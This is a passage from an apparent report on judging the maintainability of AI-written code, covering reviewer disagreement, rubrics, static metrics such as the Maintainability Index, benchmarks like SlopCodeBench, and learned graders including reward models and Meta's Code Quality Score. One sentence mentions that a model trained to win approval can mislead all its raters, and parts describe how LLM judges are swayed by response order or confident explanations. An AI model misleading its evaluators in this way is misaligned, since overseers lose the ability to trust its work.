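Reviewers may also lack information that isn't in the code. Google's raters were experienced engineers, but they hadn't written the code they were judging. Hirao and colleagues found that when a patch sharply divided core reviewers and its author later abandoned it, the problem often lay in release planning or in someone else's work on the same issue, neither of which is visible in a diff. A maintainer in METR's experiment could have rejected a golden patch because its design looked odd without the original discussion. The remedy is to give reviewers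 the issue's history and the project's plans, or to recruit people who already know them.

Reviewers sometimes disagree because they are answering different questions. In *VeeReview*, one rater's labels for part of the task tracked whether the project had merged the pull request, despite instructions to judge something else. *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) asked five experts whether reported mismatches between a specification and its code were genuine. On the 18 mismatches that all five decided, their kappa was 0.13. They disagreed partly about which interface behaviour a specification for modernizing old software should keep, which each expert has to guess unless the instructions settle it.

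Worked examples and a trial round help to expose such differences before the real ratings begin. Giving reviewers something fixed to compare against also helps. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents follow a project's rules, two raters audited 150 of the automated checks. They gave the same verdict on 94%, with a kappa of 0.72, and almost always agreed on whether a check matched the quoted sentence it came from. Six of their ten disagreements were about checks that applied to more cases than the rule did, and one extra line of instructions might have resolved those six.

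Reviewers can agree on the facts and still want different things. Nine of Google's 34 disputes were about whether to accept changes that went beyond the bug. Hirao and colleagues describe a Qt patch that one reviewer approved and another blocked because it didn't cover enough. The reviewers discussed its scope for five days without agreeing, and the author abandoned the patch and never submitted another to that project. A project can adopt a convention to settle such cases. An evaluator can choose reviewers who share the client's conventions and report each project's results separately.

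Reviewers' scores can differ because of taste or inattention, and the scores alone don't show which. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (2025) describes a way to tell them apart. Analysts compared pairs of snippets that the same developer had rated. They marked the ratings as inconsistent if the snippets were very similar but the developer called one readable and the other unreadable. They marked the ratings as consistent if a visible difference could explain them, even when the developer preferred the version with less descriptive names.

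### What averaging hides

Adding reviewers works well against inattention because different people usually miss different things. Suppose each reviewer misses a certain fault 20% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three reviewers will miss it about 10% of the time, and a majority of five about 6%. But if recognizing the fault requires knowledge that none of them has, all five will miss it.

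Differences in taste don't cancel in the same way. Suppose ten reviewers score a heavily commented file from 1 to 5. Five like the comments and give it 5, and the other five find them tiresome and give it 1. The average is 3, the same as for a file that all ten consider mediocre. Adding a hundred reviewers from the same two camps would make the average more precise, but it still wouldn't match any reviewer's opinion. A client's programmers probably belong mostly to one camp, because they work on the same code and follow the same conventions.

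Averages also make reliability figures look better. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of n raters is, under standard assumptions,

R = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

With ten raters, r = 0.26 gives R = 0.78. The JetBrains survey also reports 0.78, but Sergeyuk and colleagues don't specify whether that figure describes one developer's ratings or the average of ten developers' ratings. If it describes the average, another ten developers from the company would probably produce similar averages, but any two of them could still disagree a lot.

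A grader that learns to predict averages can therefore seem better than a human reviewer. Buse and Weimer's early readability model had a correlation of 0.63 with the average rating in their data, according to Sergeyuk and colleagues, while individual raters in such studies have a correlation of about 0.5 with the average. The model may still have predicted any particular person's opinion poorly.

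Publishing each reviewer's scores shows how much reviewers disagree. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 code-review comments into bugs, valid suggestions and noise. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 48% to 75%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's highest agreement with any expert was 72%, and that expert also agreed most with the other two. A study with only one expert could have reached quite a different conclusion about the model, depending on which expert it used.

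### Do rubrics create agreement or reveal it?

Google's pilot suggests that reviewers' standards are more alike than their verdicts without a rubric indicate, and that a good rubric helps them apply those shared standards by reminding them of the root cause and the necessary parts of a fix. The opposing view is that a rubric produces agreement by deciding disputed questions in advance or leaving them out.

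The editors of Google's rubrics deleted requirements such as "changes must be minimal" from the drafts because a correct fix didn't have to meet them. Unnecessary changes then caused nine of the 34 disputes. Shi and colleagues propose a universal rule that a patch with unnecessary changes is invalid, which should make the raters more consistent. A rule that always allows such changes should do so too, and could raise kappa just as much, so kappa can't show which rule matches what maintainers want.

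The effect is easier to isolate in experiments with LLM judges, although the results may not apply to people. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had three models grade writing tasks. When each model wrote its own rubric, their scores had an average correlation of only about 0.24. Giving them the same five headings, such as style and structure, restored 62% of the total agreement, even though each model still wrote its own criteria under them. Song and colleagues argue that much of the reliability reported for such judges may come from the shared rubric structure. But judges with different rubrics are partly grading different qualities, so low agreement between them doesn't prove that they lack a common standard.

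A rubric can also change the verdicts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) had models grade the severity of errors in AI-written clinical notes. Two models from the same family had a kappa of 0.177 without a rubric, while two from different families reached 0.662 with one. Both models in the second pair graded more severely with the rubric than without it. A clinician's grades matched the rubric exactly in 9 of 12 cases and were one grade off in the other three. This is some evidence that the rubric makes sense to an expert, but it doesn't show that clinicians would have graded so severely without it.

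Comparing reviewers' verdicts with an outside reference gives better evidence than measuring how often reviewers agree with one another. In *RubricBench* (2026), people chose the better of two responses. The same people matched the benchmark's reference answer 92% of the time with human-written rubrics, but only 61% with model-written ones. For code, the reference could be the decision of a maintainer who never sees the rubric, or the faults that appear after the merge. A rubric that increases agreement has probably clarified something real if it also helps raters predict these outcomes. Otherwise, it may only have led them to make the same mistakes. Raters can also agree because a model trained to win approval has misled them all. Even when raters agree with one another, they may not agree with users, which is one of the concerns of *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*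 (2026).

An easier test is to ask reviewers whether each patch meets the rubric and whether they would merge it. They would also list any objections the rubric doesn't cover. If the rubric has clarified a shared standard, their answers to both questions should converge. If they agree about the rubric but disagree about merging, their objections will show what the rubric left out.

Evaluators could also have two teams independently write rubrics for the same bugs. In Google's pilot, individual engineers did this, and their verdicts under their own rubrics had pairwise kappas between 0.19 and 0.39. Shi and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison with separate teams and edited rubrics. If raters using one team's rubrics agreed with raters using the other's at a kappa near 0.66, the teams would have arrived at much the same standard. A kappa near 0.3 would suggest that each rubric mostly reflects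 the preferences of the team that wrote it.

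## Can maintainability be measured from the code itself?

Human reviewers are slow and often disagree, while a program that measures code gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run. Static measures, which a tool computes by reading the code without running it, contain information about maintainability, but much of it comes from length. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill, 2024) found that a plain line count matched experts' judgements of Java files about as well as a commercial tool built for the purpose.

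### What the tools count

The simplest tool is a style checker, or linter, which compares code with a list of conventions, such as a maximum line length and naming rules. Pylint, a common linter for Python, turns its warnings into a score out of 10. Other tools measure duplication, usually as the share of lines that repeat code elsewhere, either exactly or with only the names changed. Duplicates make later work riskier because a programmer may fix a bug in one copy and miss the other.

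Cyclomatic complexity measures branching. It is the number of decision points in a function, such as `if` statements and loops, plus one. A function with no decision points has a complexity of 1, and tools often flag functions above 10.

In the wholesaler's pagination code, version B's `orders_on_page` has a loop and an `if` with two conditions, so its complexity is 3, or 4 in tools that count the second condition separately. In version A it is 1. A linter may also object to version B's loop, because Python has neater ways to go through a list. But the fault that could hide 20 orders was the stray 19 in `page_count`, a two-line function with a complexity of 1 in both versions.

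### The Maintainability Index

The Maintainability Index combines several counts into one number. Oman and Hagemeister proposed it in 1992. University of Toronto's *5.4 Measurement*, a set of course slides, describes how they arrived at it: developers rated a number of Hewlett-Packard systems written in C and Pascal, and a regression over 40 metrics picked out the key factors. The classic formula is

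MI = 171 − 5.2 ln(V) − 0.23G − 16.2 ln(LOC),

where a higher score is better and ln is the natural logarithm. LOC is the number of lines of code and G is the cyclomatic complexity. V is the Halstead volume, N × log₂(n), where N is the total number of operators and operands (roughly, the symbols, names and values in the code) and n is the number of different ones. Code with 180 operators and operands, 47 of them different, has a volume of about 1,000.

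For code with V = 1000, G = 10 and LOC = 100,

MI = 171 − 35.9 − 2.3 − 74.6 ≈ 58.

The line count removes 74.6 points, and complexity removes only 2.3. Doubling the complexity to 20 would remove another 2.3 points. Doubling the line count would remove another 11.2, or 14.8 if the volume also doubled, as it roughly would. A programmer would have to add more than 60 branches to lose 14.8 points through complexity alone.

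Cutting the code in half at an arbitrary point also raises the index, even though anyone who needs to understand the whole still has to read both halves. Each half would have 50 lines, a volume of about 500 and a complexity of about 5.5, which gives it an index of 74.

Microsoft's development tool Visual Studio uses a rescaled version. Microsoft's *Code metrics* explains that code scoring near 0 was already clearly hard to maintain, so the company set all negative scores to 0 and rescaled the rest to a maximum of 100. On this scale, the example's score of 58 becomes 34. Microsoft's *Code metrics values* gives any score of 20 or more a green rating for good maintainability. If volume and complexity grew in proportion to length, the example would stay green up to about 260 lines.

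The software engineering researcher Arie van Deursen criticized the index in *Think Twice Before Using the "Maintainability Index"* (2014). Visual Studio kept the constants from the 1990s, although an early report on the index had advised users to check that the constants fit each major system. A Python program that an agent writes today may therefore get a score whose weights come from developers' opinions of old C and Pascal code.

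### When two measures disagree

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' code with human code on Pylint score and the Maintainability Index. The benchmark has 100 tasks from 68 Python projects. In each task, agents start from an old version of a project and try to pass the tests of a version that is, on average, 233 days and 71 commits later. One agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, another changes the code to meet them, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

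On the tasks that the agents solved, 15 of the 20 models scored higher than the human code on Pylint, but all 20 scored lower on the Maintainability Index. Chen and colleagues conclude that models learn explicit, local conventions more easily than good overall structure.

The two results are compatible. An agent can raise its Pylint score by renaming variables and breaking up long lines, without changing the code's structure. Renaming has no effect on the Maintainability Index, which depends mostly on code length. If an evaluator averaged the two scores, the choice of weights could determine whether agents or people ranked higher. The evaluator would learn more by reporting both scores and checking which one predicts something that matters to the project, such as how long the next change takes.

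It is also unclear why the agents did worse on the index. The index penalizes length, yet the agents changed fewer lines than people did. Chen and colleagues suggest that people spent their extra lines on abstraction and modular design. The agents may also have added code to existing files while people created new ones, which can raise the score just as splitting code in half does. The human version also contains all the project's work over those months, including work that no test required. Win rates also don't show how large the differences were.

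For their main measure, Chen and colleagues avoided static measures and tracked test results over successive rounds. Let aᵢ be the share of the gap between the starting and target test results that an agent has closed after round i. Their EvoScore is the weighted average

e = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ,

where a higher γ gives later rounds more weight. Suppose one agent closes 60% of the gap in the first round and then makes no progress, while another reaches 30% and then 80%. With γ = 1, the first agent wins by 0.60 to 0.55. With γ = 2, the second wins by 0.63 to 0.60. The choice affected the real rankings too: GPT and DeepSeek models fell as γ rose, and Kimi and Qwen models climbed.

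Most models also broke at least one previously passing test in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two Claude Opus models avoided this in more than half of the tasks. These results come closer than a linter score to measuring maintainability in practice, but they combine the quality of an agent's earlier code with its skill at making later changes.

### Agents that extend their own code

In most benchmarks, an agent works on code that people have already organized. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents start from an empty directory and repeatedly extend their own code. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python code. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that ties its first version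 closely to Python has to rewrite much of it later. At each checkpoint, the agent receives the new specification and its earlier code, but not the tests or the previous conversation.

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. They first give each function a mass,

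mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code),

and then divide the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10 by the total. For example, a function with a complexity of 19 and 100 lines has a mass of 190. If the program also has ten functions with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines, their masses add up to 120, and erosion is 190 / 310 = 0.61. Splitting the large function into two with a complexity of 10 each would reduce erosion to 0. Orlanski and colleagues also tried cut-offs of 8 and 12, and found that erosion's weak relationship with later results stayed much the same.

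None of the 15 models passed every checkpoint of any problem. GPT 5.5 did best, with 14.8% of checkpoints fully correct. Erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to a program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 while its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, and the model never moved the shared logic into a helper. Most of the growth in verbosity came from this kind of duplication, while the density of wasteful patterns barely changed.

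Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 human-maintained Python repositories and found it on average 2.3 times as verbose and twice as eroded. Its erosion also rose faster, by 0.026 per checkpoint compared with 0.005 per sampled commit in the human repositories. The comparison of rates is weaker, because a checkpoint always adds a feature while a commit can be a small correction. The verbosity rules may also be biased toward human code, since Orlanski and colleagues wrote them partly to catch habits they had seen in agents' code. Some duplication is also deliberate. The Hugging Face library transformers has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate file for each model design.

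The benchmark's leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, includes newer models. The best score for fully correct checkpoints has risen only to 16.3%, achieved by GPT-6 Astra. Its code is less verbose than the human average but still much more eroded.

| Code | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Human repositories, average | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Agents in the original study, average | 0.44 | 0.68 |
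| GPT 5.5 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| GPT 5.5, told to avoid wasteful code | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra-high effort | 0.24 | 0.47 |

Erosion also depends on the effort setting, and GPT-6 Astra's is 0.70 at medium effort. The leaderboard now lists 341 patterns of wasteful code, up from 137, so the newer verbosity scores may not be strictly comparable with the human average.

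For the fourth row, Orlanski and colleagues told agents to avoid oversized functions, heavy nesting, needless checks and similar faults. This brought GPT 5.5's erosion below the human average, but its share of fully correct checkpoints fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. The instructions target much the same faults that the two measures count, so the lower scores don't prove that the code became easier to extend. In most cases the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next, though it started out better.

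### Redundancy that reviewers may not notice

Ordinary duplication detectors miss a function that does the same job as an existing one but uses different code. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for such functions in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project with many contributions from agents. They used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, which should be similar for functions that behave similarly. They compared every new function with those already in the project and gave each pull request the similarity score of its closest match.

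The average was 0.287 for agents' pull requests and 0.153 for people's. The two groups barely differed on conventional measures. In a larger sample of 3,858 pull requests to Python projects, agents added about 24 lines per changed file and people about 23, and very few changes in either group had high complexity.

Huang and colleagues also used a model to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments from the larger sample. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while comments on people's pull requests more often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. Huang and colleagues infer that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant, so redundancy builds up unnoticed.

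The evidence for that inference is indirect. The redundancy scores come from one project and the comments from many, and the study doesn't test whether reviewers were warmer about the redundant pull requests. A neutral comment may also mean that the reviewer saw no point in being angry at a machine. The emotion classifier was trained on general English, so it may misread technical discussion. The redundancy score takes the closest match among all the new functions, so a pull request that adds more functions has more chances to score highly.

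### Do the measures match human judgement?

Borg and colleagues tested several measures on 304 files from five open-source Java projects. At least three professionals had rated each file, and the majority considered 78% of the files maintainable. The table gives each measure's AUC, which is the chance that the measure ranks a randomly chosen maintainable file above a randomly chosen unmaintainable one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

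| Measure | AUC |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning model trained on these ratings | 0.97 |
| Code Health, from the company CodeScene | 0.95 |
| Line count | 0.95 |
| Maintainability Index, Microsoft's version | 0.89 |
| SonarQube's estimate of repair time | 0.86 |
| Average human expert | 0.83 |
| SonarQube's repair time relative to file size | 0.60 |

Tornhill founded CodeScene, Borg leads its research and Ezzouhri had been an intern there, so they had an interest in Code Health doing well. Their result for line count is more convincing because it makes their product look less necessary. Code Health still has the practical advantage of identifying specific problems, such as an overlong function, while a high line count is only a reason to split the file.

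The Maintainability Index did worse than line count even though line count is its largest component. At its standard cut-off, only 64% of the files it flagged were unmaintainable according to the experts, compared with 87% for a rule that flagged every file over 275 lines.

The ratio at the bottom of the table scored low, which matters because SonarQube, a widely used code checker, bases its A-to-E maintainability ratings on it. One five-line class got a D for three minor violations because even a short repair is long relative to five lines, but the experts had no problem with the class. Borg and colleagues point out that several studies have treated SonarQube's output as the correct answer about maintainability. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of the research, found that studies often assessed maintainability with static tools rather than by following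 the code over time. Some published findings about AI-written code may therefore reflect how the checker calculates its ratings more than how maintainable the code is.

Most of the measures beat the average expert, but only at matching the experts' majority opinion on old Java files. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that developers of such measures have historically calibrated them on human-written software, so the scores may mean something different for AI-written code.

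Timing people as they work with code is a stronger test than expert ratings, which are opinions and may reflect a dislike of long files. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) combined ten studies in which people had tried to understand 427 code snippets. Cognitive Complexity is a variant of cyclomatic complexity that counts a list of alternatives only once and adds a penalty for nesting, so an `if` inside a loop counts double. It had a correlation of 0.54 with the time people took and −0.29 with how understandable they found the code. The results for whether they answered questions correctly were mixed.

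*Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, by Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues, comes closest to testing maintenance itself. Code smells are patterns that often indicate poor design, such as a class that does too much. Six professional developers each spent three to four weeks maintaining four Java systems that did the same job but came from different companies. After adjusting for file size and the number of changes, the researchers found that none of the 12 smells they studied was significantly associated with extra effort.

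### Is it all just length?

The argument that these measures are mostly a roundabout way of counting lines is an old one. Shape of Code's *Halstead McCabe a complicated formula for LOC* (2025) suggests replacing Halstead volume and cyclomatic complexity in the Maintainability Index with corresponding line counts, and expects little change in the result. If V = 10 × LOC and G = LOC / 10, as in the example above, the formula becomes

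MI ≈ 159 − 21.4 ln(LOC) − 0.023 LOC,

which contains nothing but length.

Researchers test for this with partial correlation, which estimates how closely two quantities are related after removing the influence of a third. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) treats it as the gold standard for validating a measure, with the logarithm of line count as the third quantity. Suppose complexity correlates at 0.5 with maintenance effort and 0.8 with length, and length correlates at 0.6 with effort. The partial correlation is

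(0.5 − 0.8 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.02 / 0.48 ≈ 0.04.

*SlopCodeBench* reports that erosion, its own measure, had a correlation of only 0.17 with the cost of the agent's next checkpoint, compared with 0.50 for line count. Erosion had practically no correlation with whether the next checkpoint's tests passed. The line count result is partly to be expected, because reading code adds to an agent's costs and later checkpoints tend to involve more code.

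Defenders of the measures reply that they should be applied to functions rather than files. A file's total complexity depends heavily on how many functions it contains, but two functions of the same length can differ widely in branching. *Evidence is All We Need* (2024) cites several studies in which cyclomatic complexity did predict maintenance problems at the function level. *Revisiting the debate*, which examined about 730,000 Java methods, concludes that its predictive value depends on context, and recommends models that account for both method size and the kind of maintenance being predicted. Dividing complexity by length doesn't reliably correct for size. Every function starts with a complexity of 1, so very short functions look complex for their length, much as very short files look bad in SonarQube.

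The influence of length is also a problem in some comparisons but not others. A payroll system is longer than a calculator because it does more, so an evaluator comparing their maintainability needs to adjust for size. When an agent and a person have implemented the same feature, extra length may itself be a flaw, and adjusting for it would hide that flaw.

Most pull requests are too small for file-level measures to reveal much about them. Adding 17 lines, the average for METR's golden patches, to a 500-line file lowers the Maintainability Index by about 0.7 points, plus 0.23 for each new branch, regardless of how clear the lines are. A check for one particular fault, like those in *Needle in the Repo*, can still work on a change that small, but someone has to think of the fault in advance.

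## How does a learned grader score code?

A learned grader can penalize faults that nobody listed in advance. Developers build one by prompting an existing language model to judge the code, by training a reward model on pairs of responses, or by training a classifier on code that people accepted or rejected. The method affects what the score means and whose opinions it reflects.

### Prompting a language model

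The simplest LLM judge is an ordinary language model with a prompt. According to He and colleagues, its inputs are the kind of evaluation, the criteria, the item to judge and, optionally, a reference such as a correct solution. The model returns a score, a ranking or a choice, sometimes with an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

For the wholesaler's pagination change, the prompt might contain the one-line task, the diff and an instruction to rate readability from 1 to 5. A judge with only the diff can detect the repeated 20s in version B, but it needs the repository to determine whether the project already has a pagination function. A reference solution gives the judge a correct answer for comparison, but the judge may then penalize other correct answers. With test output, the judge doesn't have to infer from the code whether it runs.

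The explanation an author gives with the code also affects how well a learned grader judges it. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models as judges on 5,352 pairs of responses to programming tasks, with one correct and one incorrect response in each pair. The judges did better when they saw the full response, including comments and reasoning, than when they saw the code alone. The explanation evidently contains useful evidence, but a confident author can also use it to sway the verdict.

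A pointwise prompt asks the judge to score one submission. Jiang and colleagues found that judging was more accurate with pairwise prompts, which ask the judge to compare two. One likely reason is that the judge doesn't have to keep a consistent standard across submissions. But scoring ten submissions takes only ten pointwise prompts, while comparing every pair takes 45, or 90 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

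It is worth judging each pair in both orders, because a judge may favor whichever response comes first. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, general-purpose models scored 8% to 24% lower on a measure of accuracy that accounts for order. Other parts of the prompt can also affect accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) added a distracting cue to the prompt without changing the code, and one GPT-based judge's accuracy on test-writing tasks fell from 77.5% to 62.5%. A small Qwen model gave a usable answer of A or B on only about 44% of inputs.

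### Training a reward model on pairs

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns a task and one response into a score, r. To train it, developers collect pairs of responses to the same task and record which one a person preferred. The Bradley-Terry rule converts the two scores into a predicted preference:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

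Suppose response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) = 1 / (1 + 0.449) ≈ 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a person will prefer A.

Training minimizes the loss, −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person chose A, the loss is −log(0.69) ≈ 0.37. If the person chose B, it is −log(0.31) ≈ 1.17. Training adjusts the score gap in proportion to the probability the model gave to the option the person rejected, which is 0.31 if they chose A and 0.69 if they chose B. The unexpected choice, B, thus changes the model more than twice as much as A does.

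If 69 of 100 reviewers prefer A, the loss is lowest when the score gap is 0.8. If 95 of them do, it is lowest at a gap of 2.9. The gap therefore reflects how consistently reviewers prefer one response, not how much better it is. Nearly all reviewers may prefer a clear variable name to a cryptic one, but split over a design that will later create weeks of work for the client. A perfectly trained reward model would assign a larger gap to the variable names than to the designs.

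The scores also have no fixed zero. Adding 5 to both scores in a pair leaves the prediction unchanged, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute value. Since both responses in a pair answer the same task, the model could add a different constant for each task without changing any prediction. A score of 1.2 for the orders page and 0.9 for a login page therefore doesn't show that the orders page is better. No score means "good enough to merge" until someone compares the scores with real decisions. An advantage over a pairwise prompt is that the model scores each response separately, so their order can't affect the result.

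Asking people to compare code is expensive, so in *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) inferred many preferences from GitHub's history instead. If a commit was meant to make a file more readable, they counted the new version as preferred. A language model then wrote a request that the change might have answered, so these pairs contain no real client's words. The full training set has more than 350,000 pairs covering correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. It also includes programming-contest solutions and AI-written code with deliberately inserted bugs.

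Most training pairs came with an instruction naming a single criterion, so the same model could score readability and security separately. Paul and colleagues also added a penalty based on (r_A + r_B)², where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two versions in a pair, to keep the scores from drifting. A score of zero is then roughly the midpoint between the better and worse versions, but it isn't a threshold for merging code.

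Their largest model picked the preferred version in 87.6% of the readability pairs in their benchmark, compared with 75.5% for Athene-RM-70B, a larger general-purpose reward model. However, 1,371 of the 1,499 readability pairs came from much the same mining process as the training data, though from different repositories and later dates. The model has clearly learned to pick the versions that this process labels as more readable. Its training commits also date from before March 2019, so they contain few examples of the patterns common in code from today's coding agents.

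### Training a classifier on accepted and rejected code

A classifier, or discriminator, learns from individual submissions, each labeled, for example, "merged" or "rejected". It computes a number s and predicts P = sigmoid(s), the probability that the submission was merged. The loss is −log P for a merged submission and −log(1 − P) for a rejected one. This probability is easier to interpret than a reward model's score, but it depends on the mix of training examples. If projects merged 92% of the examples, a classifier that had learned nothing about code should output 0.92 for every submission.

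Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, trained classifiers on a sample of this kind. Their best classifier had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.958, compared with 0.957 for always predicting "merged". It ranked pull requests somewhat better than chance, with an AUC of 0.68, but it never analyzed what the code did. It used the description, the size of the change, the repository and the time of submission, and the lengths of the description and title were among its most useful inputs. A larger model that reads the code could still rely on features like these.

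Developers can train a grader using test results as labels instead of maintainers' decisions. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a yes/no grader with a reward of +1 when its verdict matches the test result and −1 when it doesn't. The resulting grader is a substitute for the tests and misses the problems they miss. Even if it predicted test results perfectly, it would accept all the test-passing patches that METR's maintainers rejected.

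Labels from real projects have a different problem, because they exist only for changes that reached a decision. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts. Its user throws away the worst 40 and submits the other 60, and maintainers merge 45 of those. The training data will show a 75% acceptance rate and contain none of the 40 worst attempts. A team that uses the classifier to filter all 100 attempts is applying it to a kind of code that was missing from the training data.

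Researchers narrow the sample further. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) uses a part of the AIDev collection that covers only repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Peralta and colleagues required 500, left out pull requests that were still open, and dropped another 1,249 because no person had commented on them. These filters suit a study of why maintainers reject code, but a grader trained on the result learns the standards of popular open-source projects with active reviewers, which may differ from those of the wholesaler's contractor.

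The labels can also reveal who was involved. In *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026), projects merged 80.6% of agents' pull requests when the commit record named people as both authors and committers, but 41.3% when it named only bots. People may have supervised the agent more closely in the first group, or a reviewer may have repaired the code before merging it and been named in the record as a result. In that second case, a classifier given the finished record could predict the outcome from traces of the review.

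### Judges that explore the repository or run the code

A judge can also work as an agent, searching the project and using tools before it decides. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) gives its judge up to 100 steps to explore the repository and trace its dependencies. The judge can't run the project's code, but it can write small Python scripts to check how the language behaves.

*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that reads the issue, the candidate patch and a reference patch, then writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else might break. A separate agent searches the repository to answer each question. The grader then outputs 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, and the probability it assigns to 1 is the patch's score.

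In one case, a patch for the plotting library matplotlib fixed a text-color bug and passed the tests. It used a short inline condition, while the reference patch reorganized the code around a new variable. A grader that didn't inspect the repository gave the patch 0.035 out of 1. Dockerless gave it 0.996 after its agents searched the repository and confirmed that the fix applied to both axes.

On attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, Dockerless predicted test results with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.76 for GPT-5.4 as a prompted judge. Without any questions it still reached 0.78, so exploration explains only part of its advantage. Zeng and colleagues also trained it on about 3,700 issues with known test results. Grading took about three minutes per attempt, compared with an average of 38 minutes for the coding agent to make the attempt.

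Running the code lets a judge try cases that the existing tests leave out. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing security flaws, helps refine its automated checks by using judges that can build the software and run its tests. They also assess whether a repair blocks variants of the attack that the automated check doesn't cover.

On the orders page, a judge that ran the code could find a crash on an empty list or see that the oldest orders come first, but it couldn't tell that this sorting bothers the clerks. It would notice version B's stray 19 only by reading the code or trying a different page size.

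*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared a reviewer that saw only the diff with one that could search the repository and run code. The second caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. The paper also argues that a grader for training models should differ from one that reviews people's work. A training grader can tolerate false alarms and may have extra information about the task, while a reviewer has to infer what the developer wanted and will lose users if it is often wrong.

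### Meta's Code Quality Score

Meta's Code Quality Score combines several of these designs. The system writes review comments about possible quality problems, and its scores rate those comments, not the code as a whole. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, both made by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

The "issue collector" reads a diff and lists possible problems, each with a category, a location and a reason. Wong and colleagues first trained it on about 5,000 internal changes with human review comments, after another Llama model had discarded unhelpful comments and rewritten the rest. They then trained it on 8,400 pairs of better and worse comments with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO applies the sigmoid rule without a separate reward model. In place of r, it uses how much more likely the issue collector has become to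 write a comment since this stage began.

The other model, the "issue validator", supplied the preferences in those pairs because engineers were less willing to compare two reviews than to criticize one. The validator had learned from engineers' written criticisms and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on about 1,500 changes. In the live system, it scores each of the collector's comments from 0 to 10. Low-scoring comments never reach engineers, and hand-written filters for particular categories and programming languages remove others.

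For the offline test, three commercial models flagged possible problems in 200 changes, and Wong and colleagues listed the ones that two engineers agreed on. Precision is the share of a system's comments that match this list, and recall is the share of the list that the system finds. The published figures imply a list of about 192 problems, and the approximate counts in the last two columns are based on that total.

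| System | Precision | Recall | Comments | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collector alone | 13.5% | 9.3% | 131 | 18 |
| Collector, validator and filters | 78.2% | 1.2% | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both roles, with filters | 51.6% | 11.5% | 43 | 22 |

The precision of 78.2% is therefore based on about three comments. The comparison also favors Claude, which helped write the list. Engineers could see which model had proposed each problem, and nobody looked for problems that all three models had missed.

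Meta put precision first so that engineers would trust the system. Trębacz and colleagues made the same choice, and they express the value of a comment as

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct comment saves 30 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. Each comment from Meta's full system then saves a net 16 minutes or so on average, compared with about 6 for Claude's. But Claude makes far more comments, so they save about four hours in total, while those from Meta's system save about 48 minutes. Higher precision justifies giving up that extra time only if engineers would otherwise start ignoring the comments.

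The validator agreed with engineers' thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 62% of 200 reviews, compared with 56% for the original Llama model and 50% for guessing. Its lead over Llama is only 12 reviews, which could be chance. Meta has rolled out the full system to more than 5,000 engineers, and about 60% of their ratings each week are positive, give or take 10 points. That figure leaves out engineers who didn't click a rating button. OpenAI also tracks whether authors change their code after its reviewer comments, which they do for 52.7% of comments.

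### A critic trained on what users kept

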